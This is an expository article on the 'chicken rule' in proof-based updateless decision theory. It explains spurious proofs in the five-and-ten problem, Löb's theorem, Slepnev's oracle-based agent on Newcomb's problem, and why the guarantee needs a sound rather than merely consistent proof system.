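# The chicken rule for agents that reason about themselves by proof

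## How an agent that reasons by proof can talk itself out of the better action

The chicken rule is for an idealised decision-maker, a computer program that chooses among actions by proving theorems about what each action would lead to. If the program can prove that it will not take an action, the rule makes it take that action immediately. Decision theorists also call this "playing chicken with the universe". The rule began as a patch for a fault in such programs. Without the rule, a program choosing between five dollars and ten can find a valid proof that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, and can take the five because of that proof.

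Decision theory usually starts with a function that gives how good the result of each action would be, and the agent takes the action with the best result. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that this assumes the agent is outside the world and acts on it as a player acts on a video game through a controller. An agent that is part of the world has no such function available. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider the clearest case, a deterministic program in a deterministic environment. The program will select exactly one action, so saying what "would happen" under another action means describing a world in which a deterministic program does something it does not do. They think nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of how to describe such a world.

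Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai put forward in 2009, is a family of proposals. For each option, a UDT agent works out what follows from supposing that its own algorithm outputs that option. ("Updateless" refers to how the agent handles observations, which play no part here.) In proof-based versions of UDT, the agent does this by searching for formal proofs.

### Five dollars or ten

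The agent A and the universe U are both programs. U contains A. It runs A and, based on the action A outputs, returns a number called the utility, which measures how well things went. A has two actions, five and ten, and U returns 5 if A takes five and 10 if A takes ten.

A has the source code of U and also its own. That a program can contain its own source code may look circular, but programmers have a standard technique for it, quining, in which the program carries a recipe for writing out its own full text. With both texts in hand, A looks for proofs of sentences of the form

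A = a → U = u

which one reads as "if A takes action a, then the utility is u". Once it has such a sentence for each action, it takes the action with the highest u. The two sentences that ought to settle the matter are "A = five → U = 5" and "A = ten → U = 10". Both follow from the code of U alone, without any knowledge of how A works.

Instead of reasoning about itself, A could work out what U would return if any program that took ten stood in its place. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, grants that this would give correct answers in a universe that responds only to the action. He keeps the self-referential form because he wants to understand agents that can, for instance, recognise copies of themselves by deduction and act on what their own choice implies for those copies. Soares and Fallenstein see self-reference as an advantage because nobody has to mark which parts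 of the environment are the agent; some proof will identify them however U contains them.

The problem is that "P → Q" in classical logic is a material implication, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. "If 7 is even, then 7 is a cube" is therefore true, because 7 is not even. Now suppose that A takes five. Then "A = ten" is false, so "A = ten → U = 10" is true, but so are "A = ten → U = 0" and "A = ten → U = 1000000". Every sentence of this form is true of the action A does not take, so these sentences are useless for comparing utilities.

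Requiring a conditional to be provable, and not just true, doesn't help either. If A is an ordinary program that halts, we can prove which action it takes by tracing its run to the end. Every conditional about the other action is then provable too, because the "if" part is provably false. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) gives the example that, in a computable universe, it is provable that a different choice would have made Santa appear.

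A vacuous conditional can make an action the agent doesn't take look good as well as bad. Soares and Fallenstein imagine someone applying the proof-based method to a program that always outputs "Low". It is easy to prove that this program does not output "Medium", and therefore that "Medium" would have brought the best outcome of all. The method may then recommend "Medium" even though "High" is better. The name "5-and-10" has been used for more than one kind of argument. According to *5-and-10*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this work first appeared, one version has the agent conclude that it will never take the five, infer that taking the five would yield any utility one likes, and take it for that reason. According to the same entry, whether an algorithm is open to such reasoning depends on what it may deduce about itself.

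A spurious proof is a valid proof of "if A takes a, the utility is u" that works only because A does not take a. It is called spurious because it is an unreliable guide to choosing an action.

### What a proof system can prove about itself

To see how A could come upon a spurious proof before it has decided anything, one needs a few notions from logic.

A proof system, or formal theory, is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further sentences from them. A's proof system, S, is usually Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) in which one can prove, for example, that 2 + 2 = 4. Statements about programs, such as "A = ten", can also be written in PA as statements about numbers, because a number can encode a program's text or the record of its run.

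A proof is also a finite text that a number can encode, so arithmetic can express the statement "S proves φ", which logicians write as □φ. For example, □(2 + 2 = 4) means that there is a proof in S that 2 + 2 = 4. Whenever S proves φ, it also proves □φ, because checking a finite proof is a calculation and S can carry out any finite calculation.

S is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. A system that proved both 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 ≠ 4 would be inconsistent, and would then prove every sentence. S is sound if everything it proves about the natural numbers, and so about programs, is true. If a sound system proves "A = five", then that is what A does. Soundness is the stronger property, and the example of a system that is consistent but not sound depends on a theorem of Kurt Gödel.

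According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □⊥ states that S is inconsistent, and the theorem means that a consistent S never proves "not □⊥". It follows that a consistent S cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in S. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so proving that even one is unprovable would prove that S is consistent.

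If PA is consistent, it cannot refute the statement "PA proves a contradiction", so adding that statement to PA as an axiom gives a consistent system. The new system is still unsound, because the axiom is false.

The same example yields a nonstandard model. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold, and every consistent theory has one. The ordinary numbers are not a model of the enlarged system, because none of them encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. Its models must also contain elements larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and one of these satisfies the formula for "encodes a proof of a contradiction". No one could write such a proof down, but every axiom of PA holds in the model, so nothing PA can prove rules it out. Any statement that S leaves undecided, including S's own consistency, holds in some models of S and fails in others.

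A provability oracle is an imagined device that correctly tells A whether S proves a given sentence. For example, A might ask about "A = ten → U = 10" and receive the answer yes. No program can do what the oracle does. Suber explains in *Gödel's Proof* that a mechanical procedure can always check whether a given text is a proof, but for systems of this strength there is usually none that decides whether a sentence has a proof. A program that goes through all proofs in turn will eventually confirm any provable sentence, but it will run forever on many of the others. Benson-Tilsen gives his agent an oracle to avoid these endless searches. Soares and Fallenstein excuse the use of an oracle because their algorithm is meant to define what choosing well means, not to be run.

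The last item is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if S proves □φ → φ, then S already proves φ. Here □φ means "S proves φ", so S proves "if S proves φ, then φ" only for sentences φ that it already proves, although one would like it to do so for every φ. For example, a consistent S does not prove 2 + 2 = 5, so it cannot prove "if S proves 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5" either. Taking φ to be ⊥ gives Gödel's second theorem, because □⊥ → ⊥ means that S is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* stresses how surprising Löb's result is, given that every sentence PA proves is true. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* describes the situation as "a problem of self-trust".

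Löb's theorem can also be used to produce proofs. If you can prove that a proof of φ would make φ true, you can prove φ. This doesn't help with most sentences about numbers, because proving them does nothing to make them true. Sentences about an agent that acts on proofs are an exception, because a proof can lead the agent to do what the sentence states. Patrick LaVictoire makes this connection in a note on the theorem, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released with its *New report* (2015). He writes that the theorem illustrates the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

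### The proof that A takes five

Benson-Tilsen sets out the argument in nine lines. Each line is a sentence that S proves.

1. A = five → U = 5
2. □(A = five → U = 5)
3. (∗) A finds the proof of "A = five → U = 5"
4. □(A = five) → □(A = five)
5. □(A = five) → □(A ≠ ten)
6. □(A = five) → □(A = ten → U = 0)
7. (∗) □(A = five) → A finds the proof of "A = ten → U = 0"
8. □(A = five) → A = five
9. A = five

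Line 1 follows directly from the code of U. Line 2 states that S proves line 1, which S can verify by checking the proof. Line 3 states that A finds this proof in its own search and settles on 5 as the value of taking five. The star marks a step that needs information about how A searches.

Line 4 is trivial, of the form "P → P", and introduces the supposition that S proves that A takes five. S can prove from A's code that A takes only one action, so if S proved "A = five", it would also prove "A ≠ ten", which is line 5. Line 6 follows by material implication, since from "A ≠ ten" S can derive any conditional that begins with "A = ten", including the one that ends in U = 0. Any number below 5 would work in place of 0. Line 7, the other starred step, is the claim that A would find this conditional and conclude that taking ten is worth 0.

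Under the supposition that S proves A takes five, A has recorded 5 for taking five and 0 for taking ten. A is programmed to take the action with the higher number, so it takes five. Thus, if S proves that A takes five, then A takes five (line 8). This has the form □φ → φ, so line 9 follows by Löb's theorem, without the supposition. S therefore proves that A takes five, and if S is sound, A does take five.

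We have not assumed that A prefers five or that U punishes ten, and no step contains a mistake. A acts on the conditional "A = ten → U = 0", which is true because A does not take ten, and A does not take ten because it acts on that conditional. Demski and Garrabrant concede that this sounds circular but insist that it is logically correct. The program does what its code prescribes, so the fault lies in its design, which looks as though it should lead to ten.

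### Which agents the argument reaches

If the nine lines held for every agent of this type, one could swap the two actions throughout, begin with "A = ten → U = 10", and finish with a proof that A takes ten. S would then prove both "A = five" and "A = ten", which is a contradiction. So for any given agent at least one of the two arguments must fail, and Benson-Tilsen identifies the starred steps as the weak points. Each of them goes from "there is a proof" to "A finds that proof", which depends on the order in which A would find proofs. In line 7, S must be able to prove that if there is a proof of "A = ten → U = 0", A finds it before any proof that gives ten a different value.

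For example, suppose A asks a provability oracle about possible utilities for each action and keeps the first one for which the answer is yes. For five, it asks about 5 first. For ten, it asks about 0, then 5, then 10. S can prove this order from A's source code. Line 3 holds because A asks about 5 first for five, and the answer is yes. Line 7 holds because A asks about 0 first for ten. Every step of the derivation therefore holds, and A takes five.

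The mirror-image derivation fails for the same agent at two steps. First, S would have to prove that A settles on 10 as the value of ten. A asks about 0 before it asks about 10, so S would first have to prove that the answer to the earlier question is no. That would mean proving a sentence unprovable, which S can't do, by Gödel's second theorem. Second, S would have to prove that if it proves "A = ten", then A settles on 0 as the value of five. But in that case A asks about 5 first and gets a yes. The original derivation favours the worse action only because of the order in which this agent asks its questions, and an agent with a different order may well take the ten. Benson-Tilsen identifies this self-knowledge as the danger, because an agent that knows in what order it would find proofs, if they existed, may fail to reason correctly about some of its actions.

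An agent can also end up taking the worse action because its program treats the two actions differently. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that spends a long time looking for a proof of "(A = five → U = x) and (A = ten → U = y)" with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes five; if not, it takes ten by default. Let P be the sentence "if A takes five, U returns 5, and if A takes ten, U returns 0". If P were provable, the agent would eventually find a proof and take five. The first half of P would then be true because U does return 5, and the second half because A does not take ten. S can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true, so by Löb's theorem S proves P. Given enough time to search, the agent always takes five, even though one would expect no such proof to exist. The order in which it finds proofs doesn't matter here, because every proof it is looking for leads to the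 same action. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making five the action that a successful search triggers.

Slepnev, who credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger of spurious proofs, gives another example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). A separate program finds a proof and hands it to the agent, which checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action yields a certain utility and that anything else yields no more, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works out the problem itself. Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes five, the utility is 5, and if the agent does not take five, the utility is at most 5", and suppose the program goes through all proofs until it finds one of X. If X is provable, the program delivers the proof, the agent takes five, and X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is then provable.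 The agent checks the proof, finds no error, and still gets 5 when 10 was available. Slepnev concludes that guaranteeing valid arguments is not enough, because valid arguments can lead such an agent to arbitrary actions.

His supplier is malicious by design, but he also describes how an ordinary search could reach the same result by accident. Suppose U performs a long and complicated computation before it returns 10. The natural proof that choosing ten yields 10 has to work through that computation, so it gets longer as the computation does. The spurious proof ignores this branch of the program, which it treats as never running, so its length stays about the same. A search that sensibly prefers short proofs may then reach the spurious one first.

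People don't seem to have a problem like this. Demski and Garrabrant consider someone who knows that she will take the ten and tries to imagine taking the five. She may conclude something absurd, such as that she would have to be blind. This does no harm, because she still sees that taking the five is worse and takes the ten. A formal agent can instead make the absurd prediction about the better action. Nothing then corrects the prediction, because the agent never takes the ten and so never observes what would happen, and further thought only produces the same theorem again.

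In all of these cases, the problem arises at the same step, where the reasoning passes from "A takes five" to "A does not take ten" and from there to any value at all for taking ten. An agent without access to its own source code might avoid this, but it would also lose the ability to recognise its copies, which is the reason it reasons about itself in the first place. The chicken rule leaves the agent's access intact and adds a clause to its program, meant to keep S from proving "A does not take ten" before the agent has made its choice.

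## The first published agent with the rule

Vladimir Slepnev published an agent with this clause in December 2011, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. He tested it on Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either the second of two boxes or both. The first box holds 1,000 dollars. A predictor has put 1,000,000 dollars in the second box if it foresaw that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the player would take both. If the predictor is reliable, players who take only the second box leave with 1,000,000 dollars and players who take both leave with 1,000. But one can argue for taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the first box always adds 1,000 dollars.

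In Slepnev's version the predictor can't be wrong, because it runs the player's own program. Call the action of taking only the second box "one" and the action of taking both "two". The universe is then a short program:

```
U:
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A = one, otherwise 0
    if A = one, return box2
    if A = two, return box1 + box2
```

U runs A twice, first to fill the second box and then to calculate the payment. A commenter on the post remarked that A could be a single line that always outputs "one" if Newcomb's problem were all that mattered. The reply was that Slepnev's agent works for many different universes. Its code does not refer to boxes or predictors.

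### The agent's three steps

A has the source code of U and of itself, a proof system S and a provability oracle for S. It goes through three steps:

1. For each action a, ask whether S proves "A ≠ a". If S does so for some a, take that action at once.
2. For each action a, find a number u such that S proves "A = a → U = u". If some action has no such number, stop without choosing.
3. Take the action with the largest number found in step 2.

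The first step is the chicken rule. If the second step fails, Slepnev tells the agent to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".

Slepnev gives A a halting oracle, an imagined device that tells whether any given program will eventually stop. A uses it only to learn what S proves. For step 2, A can describe a program that goes through all the proofs of S and stops at the first one that ends in "A = one → U = u" for some number u. A then uses the oracle to check whether this program stops. If it never stops, no such number exists. If it does stop, A can safely run it and read off the number.

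A therefore keeps the first value its search finds. The agent in the nine-line proof did the same and took the worse action, because the first value it found was spurious. Keeping the first value does no harm if there is only one to find.

Some readers of the post suspected circular reasoning, because A calls the oracle to ask about sentences that concern A. A halting oracle can't answer every question about programs that call it, but A only asks whether a search through the proofs of S will stop, and that search is an ordinary program that calls no oracle. S must include some information about the oracle to prove things about a program that uses it. Slepnev thought his proof needed only the fact that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

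### Two lemmas about the boxes

The first lemma is that S proves "A = one → U = 1000000" and "A = two → U = 1000".

If A outputs "one", the second box contains 1,000,000 and U returns that amount. If A outputs "two", the second box is empty and U returns 1,000. This assumes that A gives the same output both times U runs it. A is a fixed program without any input, so the two runs could differ only if the oracle gave different answers to the same question, and S can prove that it doesn't. S can therefore prove what U returns in each case from the text of U alone, regardless of how A arrives at its output.

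The second lemma is that a sound S proves no other value for either action.

Suppose S also proved "A = one → U = 42". By the first lemma, S proves "A = one → U = 1000000" as well. U returns only one number, and S can prove that 42 and 1,000,000 are different, so S proves "A ≠ one". But A asks the oracle about this sentence in step 1. The oracle answers yes, and A takes one. S has therefore proved a false sentence, so it is not sound. The same argument excludes every value of U except 1,000,000 for one and every value except 1,000 for two.

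One case needs a little more care. If S proved both "A ≠ one" and "A ≠ two", A would take whichever of the two it checked first, and this might be two. In that case "A ≠ two" would be the false sentence, and S would again be unsound. (Slepnev had first written that S would be inconsistent, and he corrected the word after a reader objected.)

Given both lemmas, A finds nothing in step 1. In step 2, it finds 1,000,000 for one and 1,000 for two, the only values there are to find. In step 3, A takes one, and U returns 1,000,000.

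The second lemma hardly depends on Newcomb's problem. To extend the result to another universe, one has to show that S proves a value for each action from that universe's code, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Slepnev mentions the symmetric prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both players run A, and U returns the first player's payoff, S can prove from the code that the two choices are the same. It then proves "A = cooperate → U = 2" and "A = defect → U = 1", and A cooperates.

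The same reasoning can work when the copy of A is hard to recognize. Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is a separate program that always gives the same output as the agent but may otherwise look nothing like it. If S can prove that the two outputs agree, it can also prove the two conditionals, and A again takes only the second box.

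### Five and ten again

For the universe that pays 5 for five and 10 for ten, S proves "A = five → U = 5" and "A = ten → U = 10" from the code of U. The danger was that S might also prove "A = ten → U = 0", and therefore "A ≠ ten". A would find the proof of "A ≠ ten" in step 1 and take ten (or five, if S also proved "A ≠ five" and A checked five first), so S would have proved something false. If S is sound, then, it has no proof of "A = ten → U = 0". A finds 5 for five and 10 for ten, and takes ten.

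The nine-line proof that A takes five breaks down for this agent. If S proved "A = five", it would also prove "A ≠ ten", which led the old agent to a worthless value for ten. The new agent would instead find in step 1 that S proves "A ≠ ten", and would take ten without searching for values.

If S proves "A = five", A now takes ten, provided it checks ten first. If A checks five first, it still takes ten unless S is inconsistent, in which case S also proves "A ≠ five" and A takes five. Löb's theorem needs "A = five" to follow from "S proves A = five" without exception, so neither order allows the last step of the nine-line proof.

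### What the rule guarantees

The guarantee holds in every universe, whatever U does with A's output. Suppose that S is sound. Then for every action a:

- the chicken rule does not fire for a;
- S does not prove "A ≠ a";
- adding "A = a" to S as an axiom gives a consistent system;
- there is at most one number u for which S proves "A = a → U = u".

The first point holds because if the rule fired for a, S would have proved "A ≠ a" and A would have taken a, so S would have proved a falsehood. The second holds because the oracle detects everything S proves, so if S proved "A ≠ a" for any action, the rule would fire for that action or for one that A checked earlier. For the third, if S together with "A = a" proved a contradiction, S alone would prove that "A = a" leads to a contradiction, which is the same as proving "A ≠ a". S would also prove "A ≠ a" if it proved two different utilities for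 the same action, as in the second lemma.

The third point can also be put in terms of models. Since S with the axiom "A = a" is consistent, S has a model in which A takes a. If S proves "A = a → U = u", that conditional holds in the model, so U returns u there. The conditional is therefore no longer true merely because A never takes a. If A does not really take a, the model must be nonstandard, since in the standard model of the natural numbers A takes the action it really takes.

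For the action A takes, the utility found in step 2 is the one U returns, because S is sound and the "if" part is true. For the other actions, we know only that S proves at most one value. The guarantee doesn't ensure that S proves any value, or that the value it proves is the one we would call right. In Newcomb's problem and in five-and-ten, the first lemma gives the right values, and the second rules out any others.

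S also can't prove which action A takes. If it proved "A = one", it would also prove "A ≠ two", which the second point rules out. Yet Slepnev concludes that A takes one. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* thought this refuted Slepnev's argument. The commenter reasoned that a proof that A takes one also shows that A does not take two, so the rule should make A take two, and the system used in the argument must be unsound.

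The mistake is to confuse the system people use to reason about A with the system A uses. Only proofs in S trigger A's rule. The argument about A depends on S being sound, which S can't prove. If S is Peano arithmetic, one can make the argument in a stronger system such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which proves that Peano arithmetic is sound. ZFC then proves that A takes one, but the oracle reports only on proofs in Peano arithmetic, which can't prove this. For the same reason, S can't prove the second lemma, which states that certain sentences have no proof in S.

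### How a step that never fires can matter

If S is sound, A goes past the first step every time without acting on it. The step still matters because what S can prove about A depends on A's whole program, including the parts that never run. The nine-line proof depends on what the code prescribes if S proves "A = five", even though S never proves this for an agent with the rule. Without the rule, the code prescribes taking five in that case, and from that S can derive that A does take five. The rule blocks this derivation. Deleting the step would bring the old proof back for any agent whose search order is unlucky.

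One commenter on Slepnev's post proposed a milder change, which was to drop the first step and choose the action with the highest utility among those that S has not proved impossible. Someone replied that if S proves the agent takes a certain action, such an agent will take it without any reason based on consequences, and called this a kind of fatalism, in which the agent asks what it is going to do instead of what it should do. If S proved "A = five", for example, five would be the only candidate left and A would take it, whatever the ten was worth. The chicken rule ensures that no action drops out of the comparison in this way.

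The rule leaves many other things provable, since S still has A's full source code and can derive a great deal from it. Nesov (2012) points out in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* that an agent of this kind needs sentences such as "this player cooperates" to be unprovable, while "if this player cooperates, the other one does too" may remain provable. In the prisoner's dilemma with two copies of A, S can't prove that either of them cooperates, but it can prove that they do the same, and A uses this second fact.

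### The likeness to the halting problem

Nesov compares the rule with the classic proof that no program can solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding for any given program whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Suppose there were a program, the predictor, that always decided this correctly. One could then write a second program that gives its own source code to the predictor and does the opposite of what the predictor outputs, running forever if the output is "stops" and stopping if the output is "runs forever". The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no predictor can be right about all programs. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, and Nesov calls the chicken rule the "diagonal step".

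A does much the same. It checks for a prediction of its own behaviour, namely a proof in S that it won't take a, and takes a if there is one. The outcome is different because the halting predictor has to answer every question, and so gets one wrong, whereas S doesn't have to prove either "A = a" or "A ≠ a". If S is sound, it can't prove anything false about A, so it proves neither. Nesov makes the general point that predictions of an agent with a diagonal step need not be false. If the method of prediction is correct by construction, it may yield no prediction.

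If A doesn't take action a, then "A ≠ a" is true but S can't prove it. Gödel's own example of such a sentence amounts to "S does not prove this sentence", so a comment under *Controlling Constant Programs* calls the rule the "Goedel diagonal (chicken) rule".

The program in the halting argument only has to run the predictor and wait for its output, which must eventually come. But an agent trying to contradict predictions made by its own reasoning would, in the simplest case, have to simulate itself up to its decision. Nesov considers this too hard in general, and therefore gives the agent an oracle that determines in one step whether a proof exists.

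### Where the rule came from

The worry behind the rule predates it. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Nesov observed that an agent that proved two different utilities for the same action could then prove that it would not take that action. He added that this "normally can't happen", so each action's consequences would look consistent to the agent even though all but one of the actions are impossible. He had no guarantee of this at the time. A reader asked why it couldn't happen, since deriving a contradiction from an assumption is a standard way to refute it. The answer in the comments relied on the chicken rule, which ensures that the agent can never prove an action impossible unless its reasoning system is faulty.

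Nesov described the rule's history in a comment on Slepnev's post, and Slepnev confirmed that the account was accurate. Participants in a decision theory discussion list had been looking for conditions under which an agent without an oracle would find the intended conditionals. In April 2011 Nesov stated one such condition: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". An action "implies absurdity" if a contradiction follows from the assumption that the agent takes it, so this is the chicken rule. Nesov wasn't sure that anyone had published a proof using it. In December, Slepnev posted a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gives a much nicer result there. A few days later Slepnev published the agent, crediting the basic idea to Nesov and himself.

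Other conditions had come up on the list, and readers of Slepnev's post soon thought of some of them independently. One was to count a conditional "P → Q" as spurious if a proof of "not P", or of Q, is shorter than any proof of the conditional itself. Slepnev objected that someone could tamper with the proof system to make some proofs longer than others, and the agent would again face the problem that arises from Löb's theorem. Another was to accept only conditionals that S can prove without any knowledge of A. His two conditionals for Newcomb's problem pass this test, but he replied that A isn't given U already divided into itself and everything else, so it has to find its own copies. A third was to have the agent act at random with some very small probability, so that no action is impossible. In the prisoner's dilemma, this would work only if the copies of the agent made their random choices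 together, which Slepnev thought unrealistic. The chicken rule doesn't require a measure of proof length or a list of copies.

Slepnev calls the first step "play chicken with the universe". In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A commits beforehand to contradict any proof that it won't take some action, and if S is sound, no such proof exists. Benson-Tilsen says this makes both the agent and the universe opaque.

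### When the agent gives no answer

Step 2 requires a provable utility for every action, but the guarantee is only that each action has at most one. For example, a universe U might return 5 if A takes five and run forever if A takes ten. S proves that if A takes ten, U never returns anything. If S also proved a utility for ten, it would prove "A ≠ ten", which the rule excludes. So A finds no utility for ten and stops without choosing, although it could have had 5 by taking five.

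Slepnev admitted that it is easy to write universes in which his agent breaks down. He hoped that the universes in which it works would roughly match the decision problems people call "fair", where the utility depends only on what the agent does, but he had no strong argument that they do. A universe that rewards agents for having a particular source code would be unfair, and one can design such a universe to punish any decision theory. Games between players with different programs were a known difficulty, since the utility of an action there also depends on what the other program does, and S may be unable to prove what that is.

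A commenter suggested giving the value 0 to any action without a provable utility. A would then take the five in the universe that may run forever. Slepnev agreed that this variation would work but was reluctant to call an agent optimal in a universe where some of its actions have no provable utility.

Stopping has an advantage over falling back on a fixed action. Demski and Garrabrant's agent had such a default, and it ended up with the five. Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, combined the chicken rule with a default. His agent cooperates if it can prove that cooperating is better, and otherwise defects. Slepnev remarked in the comments that his own agent treats all actions alike except in the chicken step, where it has to check them in some order. Nisan replied that this symmetry comes from a third option, if breaking down counts as an action. Nisan's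 default made his agent harder to analyse. He had proved that two such agents cooperate in one game, but he needed a separate argument for the mirror-image game because swapping the names of the two actions did not give him a proof.

*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a post of January 2012 (cousin_it is Slepnev's user name), points out that step 3 also has a hidden requirement, which is that A must be able to tell which of two utilities is larger. Whole numbers and fractions are easy to compare because they have a standard written form. Real numbers have no such form, and the post argues that no general method can decide whether two of them are equal, even with an oracle. Which of two real numbers is larger may even depend on what A does. The post proposes that A look for proofs that an action yields at least u, where u is always a fraction, and stop after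 a fixed time. That version needs neither the oracle nor the chicken rule, but somebody has to choose the time limit.

Slepnev used an oracle to avoid limiting the length of proofs. An earlier version of his agent searched for proofs up to a set length, and he disliked having a "magic constant" in the code that couldn't be derived from the universe program. Without a limit, though, the search might find a spurious proof and stop there. Combining the oracle with the chicken rule solves both problems and gives an exact sense in which a choice can be optimal. If S proves a utility for every action, A takes the action with the highest proven utility.

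Nobody can build this agent, because it needs an oracle. Slepnev accepted this because he was trying to define mathematically what optimising means, and thought it too early to look for a good optimiser. An agent that runs on a real machine has to do without the oracle, but Nesov notes that it only has to avoid predicting its decision before making it.

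## Why a consistent proof system is not enough

The guarantee for Slepnev's agent requires S to be sound. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* originally claimed that consistency was enough, because if S proved "A ≠ one", A would take one, making S inconsistent. A reader called Misha objected that S would be inconsistent only if it also proved "A = one", and that A may take one without S being able to prove it.

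Misha had in mind an agent that checks two before one. To prove "A = one", S would have to prove that A gets past its first check, which means proving that S has no proof of "A ≠ two". By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent S can't prove that any sentence is unprovable. Slepnev agreed and changed "inconsistent" to "unsound", because his argument showed only that S had proved something false about A.

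The objection depends on the order Misha chose. If A checks one first, there is no earlier check to get past, and the original wording is correct. Consistency alone is enough to protect only the first action in the checking order.

### The first action checked

A checks the actions in the order a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. We say that S disproves an action a if it proves "A ≠ a". A takes the first action that S disproves.

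Unlike Slepnev, we need to assume that S can prove the oracle's answers are correct, not just that they never change. This lets S derive "□(A ≠ a₁) → A = a₁" from A's code.

A commenter on Slepnev's post showed that S is then inconsistent if it disproves the first action. Suppose S proves line 1 below. It then proves the other lines too:

1. A ≠ a₁
2. □(A ≠ a₁)
3. □(A ≠ a₁) → A = a₁
4. A = a₁
5. ⊥

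Misha doubted that S could prove line 2, but S only has to check the proof of line 1. Line 3 is the chicken rule for a₁, line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3, and line 5 follows from lines 1 and 4. A consistent S therefore never disproves a₁.

S can formalize this whole argument, so it also proves "□(A ≠ a₁) → □⊥", meaning that if S proves the agent does not take the first action, then S is inconsistent.

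### The second action and the rest

The commenter added that the proof would extend to the second action and beyond. Someone else tried this for an agent with two actions and got a weaker result. They showed that if S disproves the second action, then S + Con(S) is inconsistent, where S + Con(S) is S with the sentence "S is consistent", written Con(S), as an extra axiom. In that case S refutes Con(S), which means that S proves its own inconsistency.

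Here is the derivation. Suppose S proves line 1:

1. A ≠ a₂
2. □(A ≠ a₂)
3. □(A ≠ a₂) → (A = a₂ or □(A ≠ a₁))
4. □(A ≠ a₁)
5. □(A ≠ a₁) → □⊥
6. □⊥

Line 3 comes from A's code. If S disproves a₂, A takes a₂ unless the chicken rule has already made it take a₁, which happens only if S disproves a₁. Lines 1 and 2 leave only the case where S disproves a₁, which is line 4. Line 5 is the result for a₁, and line 6 follows.

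The derivation reaches □⊥ but can't go on to ⊥. S therefore proves its own inconsistency, which a consistent but unsound system can do.

The same argument works for further actions. Here □ᵏ⊥ means ⊥ with k boxes in front of it, so □²⊥ is □□⊥. If S disproves a₃, it proves that the rule has fired for a₁ or for a₂. The results for those two actions can be proved inside S, so S proves that □⊥ or □²⊥ holds. Since □⊥ implies □²⊥, S proves □²⊥.

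For the general case, suppose S proves "□(A ≠ aⱼ) → □ʲ⊥" for every j smaller than k. If S proves A ≠ aₖ, it also proves that the rule has fired for some earlier action, so one of □⊥, □²⊥, …, □ᵏ⁻¹⊥ holds. Each of these implies □ᵏ⁻¹⊥, so S proves □ᵏ⁻¹⊥. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "□(A ≠ aₖ) → □ᵏ⊥", and the same argument then applies to the next action.

The converse also holds. If S proves □⊥, it proves that it proves every sentence, including "A ≠ a₁". It then proves that A takes a₁, and so disproves every later action. If S proves □²⊥, it proves that it disproves a₂. It then proves that A takes a₁ or a₂, and so disproves a₃ and every action after it. The same argument extends to later actions, so S disproves the k-th action exactly when it proves □ᵏ⁻¹⊥.

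For an agent with two actions, the rule therefore never fires if and only if S does not prove □⊥, which is equivalent to S + Con(S) being consistent. With n actions, the condition is that S does not prove □ⁿ⁻¹⊥. Soundness guarantees this for any number of actions, but it is enough for S to be consistent and to prove "S proves φ" only when S does prove φ. If such an S proved □ⁿ⁻¹⊥, it would also prove □ⁿ⁻²⊥, and so on down to ⊥, contradicting its consistency.

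These conditions don't depend on U or on any part of A's program other than the rule. So if the rule fires for one agent's second action, it fires for the second action of every agent that has the rule and uses the same S. The commenters wanted this result for games where both players have the rule.

### A consistent system that makes the agent take five

Let S be PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent", the standard example of a system that is consistent but not sound. Suppose A faces the choice between five and ten and checks ten first.

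S contains all the axioms of PA, so any contradiction in PA is also a contradiction in S. With its extra axiom, S therefore proves □⊥, where □ means "provable in S". It follows that S proves "S proves A ≠ ten". A's code makes A take ten at once in that case, so S proves "A = ten" and, since A takes only one action, "A ≠ five".

A first uses the oracle to check whether S proves "A ≠ ten". S does not, because S is consistent and ten is the first action checked. A then checks whether S proves "A ≠ five". S does, so A takes five and gets 5.

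A never compares utilities, so it would still take five if ten paid a million. If it checked five first, it would take ten, again without comparing payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that uses this S and checks one-boxing first takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

The commenters proved the general form of this result, which is that A takes the second action it checks if S is consistent but S + Con(S) is not. Their proof assumed that A has only two actions, and its author didn't know how to handle more. The result for the first action extends the proof to any number of actions, because a consistent S never disproves a₁. A therefore always moves past a₁ and takes a₂.

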